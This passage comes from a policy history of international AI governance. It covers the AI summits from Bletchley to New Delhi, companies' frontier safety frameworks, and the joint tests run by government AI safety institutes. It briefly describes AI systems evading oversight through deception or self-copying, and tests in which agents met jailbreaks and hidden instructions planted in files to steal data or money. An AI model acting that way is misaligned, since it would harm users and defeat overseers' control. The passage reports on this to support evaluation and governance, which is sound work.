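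Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could use the same method, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote, and they probably have enough votes. But much of the landmine treaty's influence came from countries that are now reluctant. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all joined it, so the United States faced pressure from its own allies. On autonomous weapons, Britain and Japan resist binding rules, and France and Germany are hedging. Generals had also come to see anti-personnel mines as an old weapon of modest value, whereas many expect autonomy to decide future wars.

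A treaty without the main military powers would thus do little at first to restrain the armies most likely to use these weapons. China's position would matter a good deal. It abstained on the 2025 resolution. Since 2018 it has said that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines such weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. China and the United States have also discussed human control over military AI (see "Talks between the United States and China").

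Such a treaty could still ban its members from making, buying or hosting the weapons, and ban their companies from supplying parts. Turkey and Israel, two of the countries resisting binding rules, sell drones to many others, so these bans would reduce the market for cheap drones of the kind Tegmark and Russell feared most. The new mandate makes an early move toward such a treaty less likely, because governments that dislike confrontation can say the expert group should be allowed to finish its work in 2028.

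## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In September 2023, seven weeks before the first AI summit, Tegmark's institute advised the British hosts to leave autonomous weapons off the agenda. It argued that a treaty process for them was already emerging elsewhere and that covering too many subjects could delay agreement on civilian AI. The summit's declaration does not mention autonomous weapons.

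Unlike the weapons talks, the summits do not need consensus. A summit's host drafts a political declaration, negotiates the wording with other governments and publishes it with a list of the governments that endorse it. A government that dislikes the text can decline to endorse it. Judging the summits requires looking at the declarations' wording, which governments endorsed them, and the promises companies made at the second summit.

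### Bletchley, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre during the Second World War. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union attended, along with researchers and the heads of leading AI companies. Sunak had invited China despite objections within his party, and China sent a vice-minister. All the governments present endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), and New Zealand joined them a year later.

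The best-known passage of the Bletchley Declaration concerns frontier models. The governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models' most significant capabilities, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does things its makers never wanted. When Tegmark published *Life 3.0* six years earlier, hardly any government treated these risks as its business, but the United States and China both signed the declaration.

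The countries' commitments at Bletchley were much milder. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks through existing international bodies. Each country would develop its own policies, which might differ from those of others. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and controlling dangerous capabilities, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. Ord had asked governments to foster international collaboration on safety, and they did so in language about as loose as his.

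The Future of Life Institute had wanted a good deal more. Tegmark and the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, signed *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), which opens with a quotation from Russell and contains a complete draft declaration. Under that draft, governments would have agreed to:

- meet every six months;
- require independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before release;
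- monitor whoever holds large concentrations of computing power;
- restrict the open release of models with dangerous capabilities;
- set up a working group to design a new global agency for advanced AI, with a blueprint ready for the next summit.

A roadmap attached to the draft added licences for large training runs.

Sunak's government agreed with the institute about the problem and about who should attend, and it invited China. The governments at Bletchley called many of the risks "inherently international", much as the institute had. But they left out every mandatory measure and preferred existing bodies to a new agency. Sunak had said a few days earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate. Even the six-monthly timetable held only for the second summit. The third came nine months later, and the fourth a year after that.

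On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss how governments and companies might test new models. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the chair's statement, lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China was not among them. So although a wide group shared the warning, a narrower group of American allies and partners took up the practical work from the start. The British government also launched an AI safety institute and commissioned an international scientific report (see "The network of AI safety institutes and the shared scientific report").

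### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments issued two main texts, and *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. The same group had met without China on the second day at Bletchley. In the declaration, they ranked innovation and "inclusivity" equally with safety as goals, a first sign of the direction later summits would take.

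The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which is the most precise text on extreme risk from any of the summits. It said a model could pose "severe risks" if it could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work out, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit in France. The British hosts, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government, 2024), called this the first time that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, but the Paris statement nine months later did not include any.

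China took part in the ministers' discussions in person but did not sign the ministerial statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China also stayed out of the leaders' declaration, without ruling out future participation. The rest of the Bletchley group signed the ministerial statement, except Brazil and Ireland, and Mexico and New Zealand joined. Of the three countries in the group that did not sign, only China had frontier developers of its own.

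#### What the companies promised

The most concrete result of the summits was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to on the opening day in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China joined in February 2025, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025).

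The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), sets out a procedure. Each company promised to:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close each model comes.
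3. Describe the safeguards that would keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).
4. Decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and carry on only if the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case, when no safeguard can achieve that, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.
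5. Assign staff and resources to all this, report on it publicly, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

The companies were to show how they had done this by publishing a safety framework, a document about severe risks, before the French summit.

Suppose a company worries that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. It would define beforehand how much help is too much, and test the model for it. If the model reached that level, the company would add safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests, and check whether they worked. If the safeguards failed, it would have to stop. Anthropic went through part of this sequence in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help.

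The promise to stop is the closest that leading developers have come to the Asilomar principle against cutting corners on safety, because rivals accepted the same restraint at the same time. However, each company sets its own thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them, and may change its approach if it publishes its reasons. The companies said that their thresholds should take account of their home governments' views and match any relevant international agreements, but no such agreement on frontier AI existed. Ministers were counting on the companies to help them identify thresholds, so each side was partly waiting for the other.

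Several people who welcomed the commitments saw them as a beginning. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (UK government, 2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report, said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought they laid a foundation for domestic law.

#### Which companies kept their word

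The deadline was 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Some of these companies later caught up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists the 20 signatories' status as of December 2025 in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

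| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Had published a framework for severe risks (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had published something narrower (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

All three Chinese signatories are in the last row, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out. But in December 2024, 17 Chinese developers made separate voluntary commitments to manage risk and define "realistic safety risk baselines", according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

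Twelve of the 20 companies published a framework, which is a poor record when the promise was only to publish a document, but the deadline still seems to have had some effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the commitments were modelled on them, so any effect would show in the other nine. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, found that companies had announced more than half of all the frameworks during 2025, the year they were due. Some of those companies might have written one anyway, but so many announcements in so short a time suggest that the summit led companies to act sooner.

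In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, which they drew largely from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent; the median was 18 per cent. They acknowledge that this is a harsh standard for a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of the 12 companies fell well short of what their competitors had shown to be possible.

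The companies scored low on several things they had promised in Seoul. The commitments specify that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Yet every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" pausing development or would act "as appropriate", and left it unclear who would make the final decision. Nine of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less on measures against losing control of an AI system, the danger that most worried Tegmark, Russell and Ord. The companies did better at setting a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten scoring at least 50 per cent.

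These marks are for documents, and a company might behave better or worse than its document. Outsiders can rarely tell which, so *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for independent reviewers. It names Anthropic and G42 as companies that had already promised to commission such reviews. The record on earlier voluntary promises is not encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report* update cites a study in which companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft.

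Companies have also been rewriting the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification, despite promising in Seoul to explain their changes. Some developers now measure risk against what competitors are doing. OpenAI's April 2025 version, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies adopt that rule, one careless rival can lower the standard for all of them, which is how the books expected race dynamics to work.

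In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored highest. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped its earlier promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The company reasoned that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. By METR's count, it has revised the policy several more times since. Dropping the unilateral promise undercuts the fourth step of the Seoul procedure, because a promise to halt that depends on others halting too does little to slow a race.

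The most recent general assessment is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which covers company conduct beyond the frameworks. It comes from Tegmark's own institute, which campaigns for regulation and so is not a neutral grader. Anthropic again received the highest grade, while xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek failed. xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments and DeepSeek had not, so signing seems to be a poor guide to how careful a company is.

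Some of what 16 companies volunteered to do in Seoul is now a legal requirement in two large markets, the EU and California. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note, though, that it is not yet clear exactly what would count as a violation. If a company writes "may consider" in its framework, it will be hard to prove that the company broke it.

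### Paris, February 2025

France dropped the word "safety" from the title of its meeting, the AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron chaired it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the final statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

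Much of the news was about money. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI just before the summit, and the European Commission followed with a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. Environmental groups and energy officials also had a larger role than at Bletchley. The International Energy Agency agreed to track AI's electricity use. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (French ecology ministry, 2025) describes an alliance of 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, to reduce AI's environmental impact.

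The governments' statement called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical, and warned against market concentration. On the day, 58 countries signed it, including China and India, according to *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (The Brussels Times, 2025). The list later grew to 61 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*. The EU's member states had approved the text on 6 February, and the official record of that approval, *End of written procedure* (Council of the European Union, 2025), classes the text as an "NBI", a non-binding instrument.

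On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not ask whether the companies had kept those commitments, although the deadline fell that week. They mentioned risks to the integrity of information but did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

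The United States and Britain refused to sign, for largely different reasons. Vice President JD Vance gave the American view in a speech on the second day. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power stations and chip factories. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, criticised European rules on online platforms and data, and promised that American AI would remain the world's standard. With a Chinese vice-premier in the audience, he also cautioned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

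Vance represented an administration that had taken office three weeks earlier. The United States had signed both previous texts under President Biden, so its change in position owed more to the election than to the French text. But the new administration also had much to dislike in that text's language about inclusion, sustainability and governance.

Britain, which had started the summits, also stayed out, but its explanation suggested that the statement said too little about danger, whereas its closest ally, the United States, thought governments were talking about danger too much. A British government spokesperson said that it agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the "harder questions around national security". Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which Downing Street denied.

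### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth meeting, India's AI Impact Summit, was the first in a developing country. Many participants hoped it would help middle powers keep the benefits of AI from going to a handful of American and Chinese companies. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Most people expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday. Both the United States and China supported it.

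By then 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised the total to 91 within three days, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026). The 91 are 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) includes Britain, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Probably few other recent statements on a contested technology have had the support of all five.

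They could support it because it requires almost nothing of them. The declaration has seven themes, including wider access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency. Under most of them, the governments "take note" of a platform, charter or set of principles that India had prepared. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, while "safety" and "risk" never appear. Nor does the declaration mention that governments had ever worried about losing control of AI. Its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and says that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

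The United States signed but still opposed international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the country totally rejected global governance of AI. Companies made new promises in New Delhi about sharing anonymised statistics on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but they did not revisit the Seoul thresholds.

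### From "catastrophic" to silence

The table compares the four texts to show how much the governments' language changed in 27 months. For Seoul, it uses the ministerial statement because that had more signatories than the leaders' declaration and covered risk more fully.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | Wording on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
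| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | "Severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons and from AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Signed | None, beyond praise for the earlier summits' work on safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Signed | Signed | None |

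In Seoul, the summits' wording on AI risk became less dramatic but more useful, since an official can test whether a model helps with chemical weapons but cannot easily test whether it is "catastrophic". The wording weakened mainly between Seoul and Paris.

The United States and China signed the same text only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi. The Bletchley text contained a general warning but no measures, and the New Delhi text contained neither. Whenever a text was more definite, one of the two countries did not sign it.

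#### Did the summits abandon safety?

Before the Seoul meeting, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, was already urging governments to keep catastrophic risk as the central focus and to meet twice a year. Its *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* argued that such risks are global and need their own forum, whereas countries can govern most other uses of AI at home. By that standard the summits have failed. Governments changed the summits' title, dropped the warning about catastrophic risk, and never delivered the shared thresholds they had planned. AI models became far more capable over the same period, so the risk going away can't explain these changes.

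The opposite view is that a broader agenda kept more countries involved. Most countries have no frontier developers, so their governments have little reason to keep sending ministers to discuss the safety of other countries' products. They have much more reason to attend if the talks also cover access, jobs and electricity. The number of countries endorsing the final text rose from 28 to 89. Those countries could matter later, since a General Assembly vote or a treaty modelled on the landmine ban depends on how many countries support it. The organisers in Paris and New Delhi could also fairly say that they had not invented the wider agenda, since the Bletchley text refers to health, education, climate and the development gap between countries. Even the Future of Life Institute had suggested that the British hosts present harms that simple algorithms had already caused, such as the Dutch scandal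 in which officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud.

Technical work on severe risks continued in the safety institutes and the scientific report, while the EU and California passed laws on frontier models. A summit of 90 governments may be a bad place to decide how to test a model for knowledge of nerve agents. On this view, the summits kept to diplomacy and handed the hard questions to smaller groups.

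The wider agenda explains the long list of signatories fairly well, but not why the drafters in New Delhi dropped the warning. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, in a text that also addressed their interest in development. The New Delhi drafters could have kept one sentence of the warning alongside the passages on skills and access. A broad agenda also failed to secure every signature in Paris, where the United States and Britain both refused to sign the statement.

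The American change of government probably accounts for more of the loss. After Vance's speech, a host who wanted the United States to sign had good reason to leave safety out, and the United States did sign in India. This is an inference, because the governments have not published their negotiating drafts. The change of government cannot explain Paris, where the hosts played down extreme risk and the United States still did not sign. The French had chosen their themes well before the American election, so part of the shift was a deliberate choice by hosts with their own industries to promote.

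#### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the Geneva summit and spoke of focusing on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. Six months later, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Council, 2026), his government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI".

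Safety is back on the programme, though "use" is a narrower subject than the development of frontier models, which worried the governments at Bletchley. The stated aim is now to produce partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches, and the announcement does not mention rules. In November, Gerhard Andrey, a member of the Swiss parliament, insisted in *Parldigi direkt* (2026) that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo.

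## The network of AI safety institutes and the shared scientific report

While the summits moved on to investment and access, scientists continued to study severe risks for governments. Many work for AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Others write the International AI Safety Report, a regular research summary requested by the governments at Bletchley.

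### What an institute does

Britain and the United States set up the first two institutes in November 2023. The British institute grew out of a task force that Sunak had created earlier that year, and the American one was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement.

An institute's staff test what a model can do, ideally before its developer releases it. They might ask it for help with a biological weapon, give it hacking exercises, or try to bypass its safeguards. They report their findings to the developer, so that it can fix the weaknesses, and to their own government. They also spend much of their time working on testing methods, because there is no settled way to measure these abilities.

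The ten countries and the EU that agreed the leaders' declaration at the Seoul summit also issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as "technical organisations" that help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

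The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU. China is not a member, and it was not part of the talks on safety testing at Bletchley. Chinese research bodies formed their own counterpart in February 2025.

### The joint tests

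The network has run three joint testing exercises. In each, the institutes were more interested in their own methods than in the models.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October and November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual exam questions | 14, for the exam questions only |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Handling harmful requests and attempts to get round safeguards | 10 |
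| Third, July 2025 | Four unnamed models, two in each part | Resisting fraud and data theft; hacking exercises | 9, for fraud and data theft only |

#### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot on a Meta model that anyone could download, knowing the tests were too easy to reveal much about it. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems for schoolchildren, Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, several points below the other two, although all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

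The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* traces the gap between the teams' scores to how each team's software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much the model was allowed to write. The teams found this only by sharing their code and reading each other's transcripts. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, compared with 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States.

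A second gap came from differences in prompting rather than a mistake. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the passage does not answer every question, the model scored 82.7 when the American institute tested it, 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. The Americans had spent longer refining their instructions and had told the model to reason before answering. Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on some test of dangerous knowledge. If the three institutes' scores differed this much on that test, only the American institute would find that the model had passed the threshold. A government that wanted its own company's model to stay below the threshold would also have a reason not to try very hard to raise its score.

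#### Ten languages

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member of the network except the United States as a participant. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. People who knew each language marked the answers, as did another AI model.

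Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) that one of the two models gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area tested.

The AI judge was not reliable enough to work alone. It disagreed with the human markers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 per cent in Japanese. Usually the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge had treated the warning as sufficient. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The judge passed an answer that explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice, but the human marker failed it.

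Local law caused another difficulty, because institutes that share a test can still differ over which answers are wrong. The Canadian team marked the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. It found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test respect for copyright, could not do so in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016.

#### Agents

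The third and largest exercise accompanied a meeting of the network in Vancouver. It dealt with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, while in others the user wanted something harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The better agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the weaker one about 23 per cent.

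These results look alarming beside those for chat, but they partly reflect the agents' incompetence. On the harmless tasks, markers could fail an agent for refusing to help or for being unable to use its tools. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canadian testers found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, apparently because the agents were worse at carrying them out. The testers expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The AI judges did worse than in the chat test, disagreeing with human markers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and language.

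The British institute led the part on hacking. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes that three members ran these tests, namely Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office. The testers gave two open models 119 exercises, drawn from two collections, in which the models had to find a hidden piece of text. They changed one setting at a time, such as the tools available or the randomness of the model's output. Most changes made little difference, although more randomness hurt one model's performance. The choice of collection mattered far more, because one was much harder than the other.

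Faults in the tests also affected the scores. In one exercise, the instructions named the wrong file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Overall, the testers found signs of technical faults in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. An outsider who sees only a low score therefore can't tell whether the model is weak or the test is faulty.

South Korea and Singapore have also run a smaller joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data while doing customer service and office work. Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes the test.

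### Access to unreleased models

The institutes could run most of the models in these exercises themselves, because the developers had published the weights. Testing a model before its release requires the developer's permission, because only the developer has it. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the American institute, and by the end of that year American and British testers had jointly examined a new model from each company before its release.

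Membership of the network does not give an institute the right to see a model or delay its release. Those powers have to come from national or regional law. The clearest example is the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and, as a last resort, order its withdrawal from the EU market.

In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers, according to a press report relayed in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reportedly wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) adds that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month. By 11 October the administration had changed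 its mind, according to a *Telegraph* story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain coordinates the network, but the government of another member, the United States, had been able to interrupt its work with only a request to two companies.

The American government also relies on voluntary cooperation from companies at home. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an executive order asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. The framework for testing those models is voluntary, and the White House had still not published it in September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This makes it hard for the network's other members to align their tests with the American framework.

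### From safety to measurement

Since 2025 the two founding institutes and the network itself have all dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain was the first to do so, renaming its body the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's work on severe risks, which had been its main focus from the start, changed little.

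The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that regulation had held innovators back in the name of national security. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it was still tiny. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says this raised concerns about the center's independence.

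The network followed in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, by renaming itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of testing. The new name also made it easier for the United States to remain a member under the Trump administration, which it did, though no government gave that as a reason for the change. In February 2026 the network issued a list of agreed practices and open questions, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced.

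The network had just finished its first guide to good practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that the network still had the same ten members.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside organisations that test models. It advises them to define what they want to measure before they start, record every change, and check AI judges against human ones. The reports on the joint tests contain similar lessons.

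But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Governments would need both kinds of test to apply the Seoul definition of "severe risks", which covers help with weapons and evasion of oversight. The network may cover these subjects later, and its members plan to work on agents next.

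Secrecy will make that work harder. In an article for the network, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible about tests, but accepted that evaluators should withhold details about weapons, hacking and effective jailbreaks. Institutes can publicly compare scores on arithmetic, but governments that trust one another will have to compare the most important results in private.

### The International AI Safety Report

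Bengio's report relies on published research, so companies don't have to open their models and governments don't have to reveal secrets. This has allowed a much wider group of countries to take part. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Two shorter updates followed that autumn. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the writers wanted to keep decision-makers informed between editions. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, ahead of the New Delhi summit.

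Both editions of the scientific report cover general-purpose AI and divide its risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. The British government commissioned it, and the AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

Governments can comment on the International AI Safety Report but do not control it. For the 2026 edition, twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) lists China, India, Brazil and Kenya among those countries and states that the panel gave technical feedback only. Introducing the edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) say that the experts who wrote it "collectively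 had full discretion" over the content. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first edition but withheld its support from the second.

When experts disagree, the report describes the range of opinion without trying to settle the matter. On whether people could lose control of AI, the 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is honest and probably helped keep sceptics involved, but a minister who wants to know whether to act learns only that experts are divided. Governments that act early may impose useless rules, but if they wait for proof they may act too late, a problem the 2025 edition called the "evidence dilemma". The report endorses no particular policy and leaves the choice to governments.

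#### The comparison with the climate panel

Russell and Ord both pointed to the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as a possible model. Like the IPCC, Bengio's report summarises existing research without doing its own, draws on experts from many countries, and avoids telling governments what to do.

The main difference is who approves the text. The IPCC is an organisation of 195 governments, whose delegates must agree on every sentence in the summary of each major report. The process is slow, with a full set of reports taking five to seven years, and it gives oil producers a chance to weaken the wording. But no government can easily dispute the finished summary, because its own officials accepted it.

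No government has to accept anything in Bengio's report. This lets the writers publish every year and say what they think, which suits a technology that changes so quickly. It also means that a government can ignore the findings without penalty, and that one government pays for much of the work. The UN has since created a scientific panel with a wider mandate (see "The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI").

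#### The Singapore Consensus

Scientists have also tried to agree on what to study next. In April 2025, about 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore. They included people from American and Chinese universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark all helped plan the meeting. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of the meeting and was published in May, builds on Bengio's report and sorts the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems after their release.

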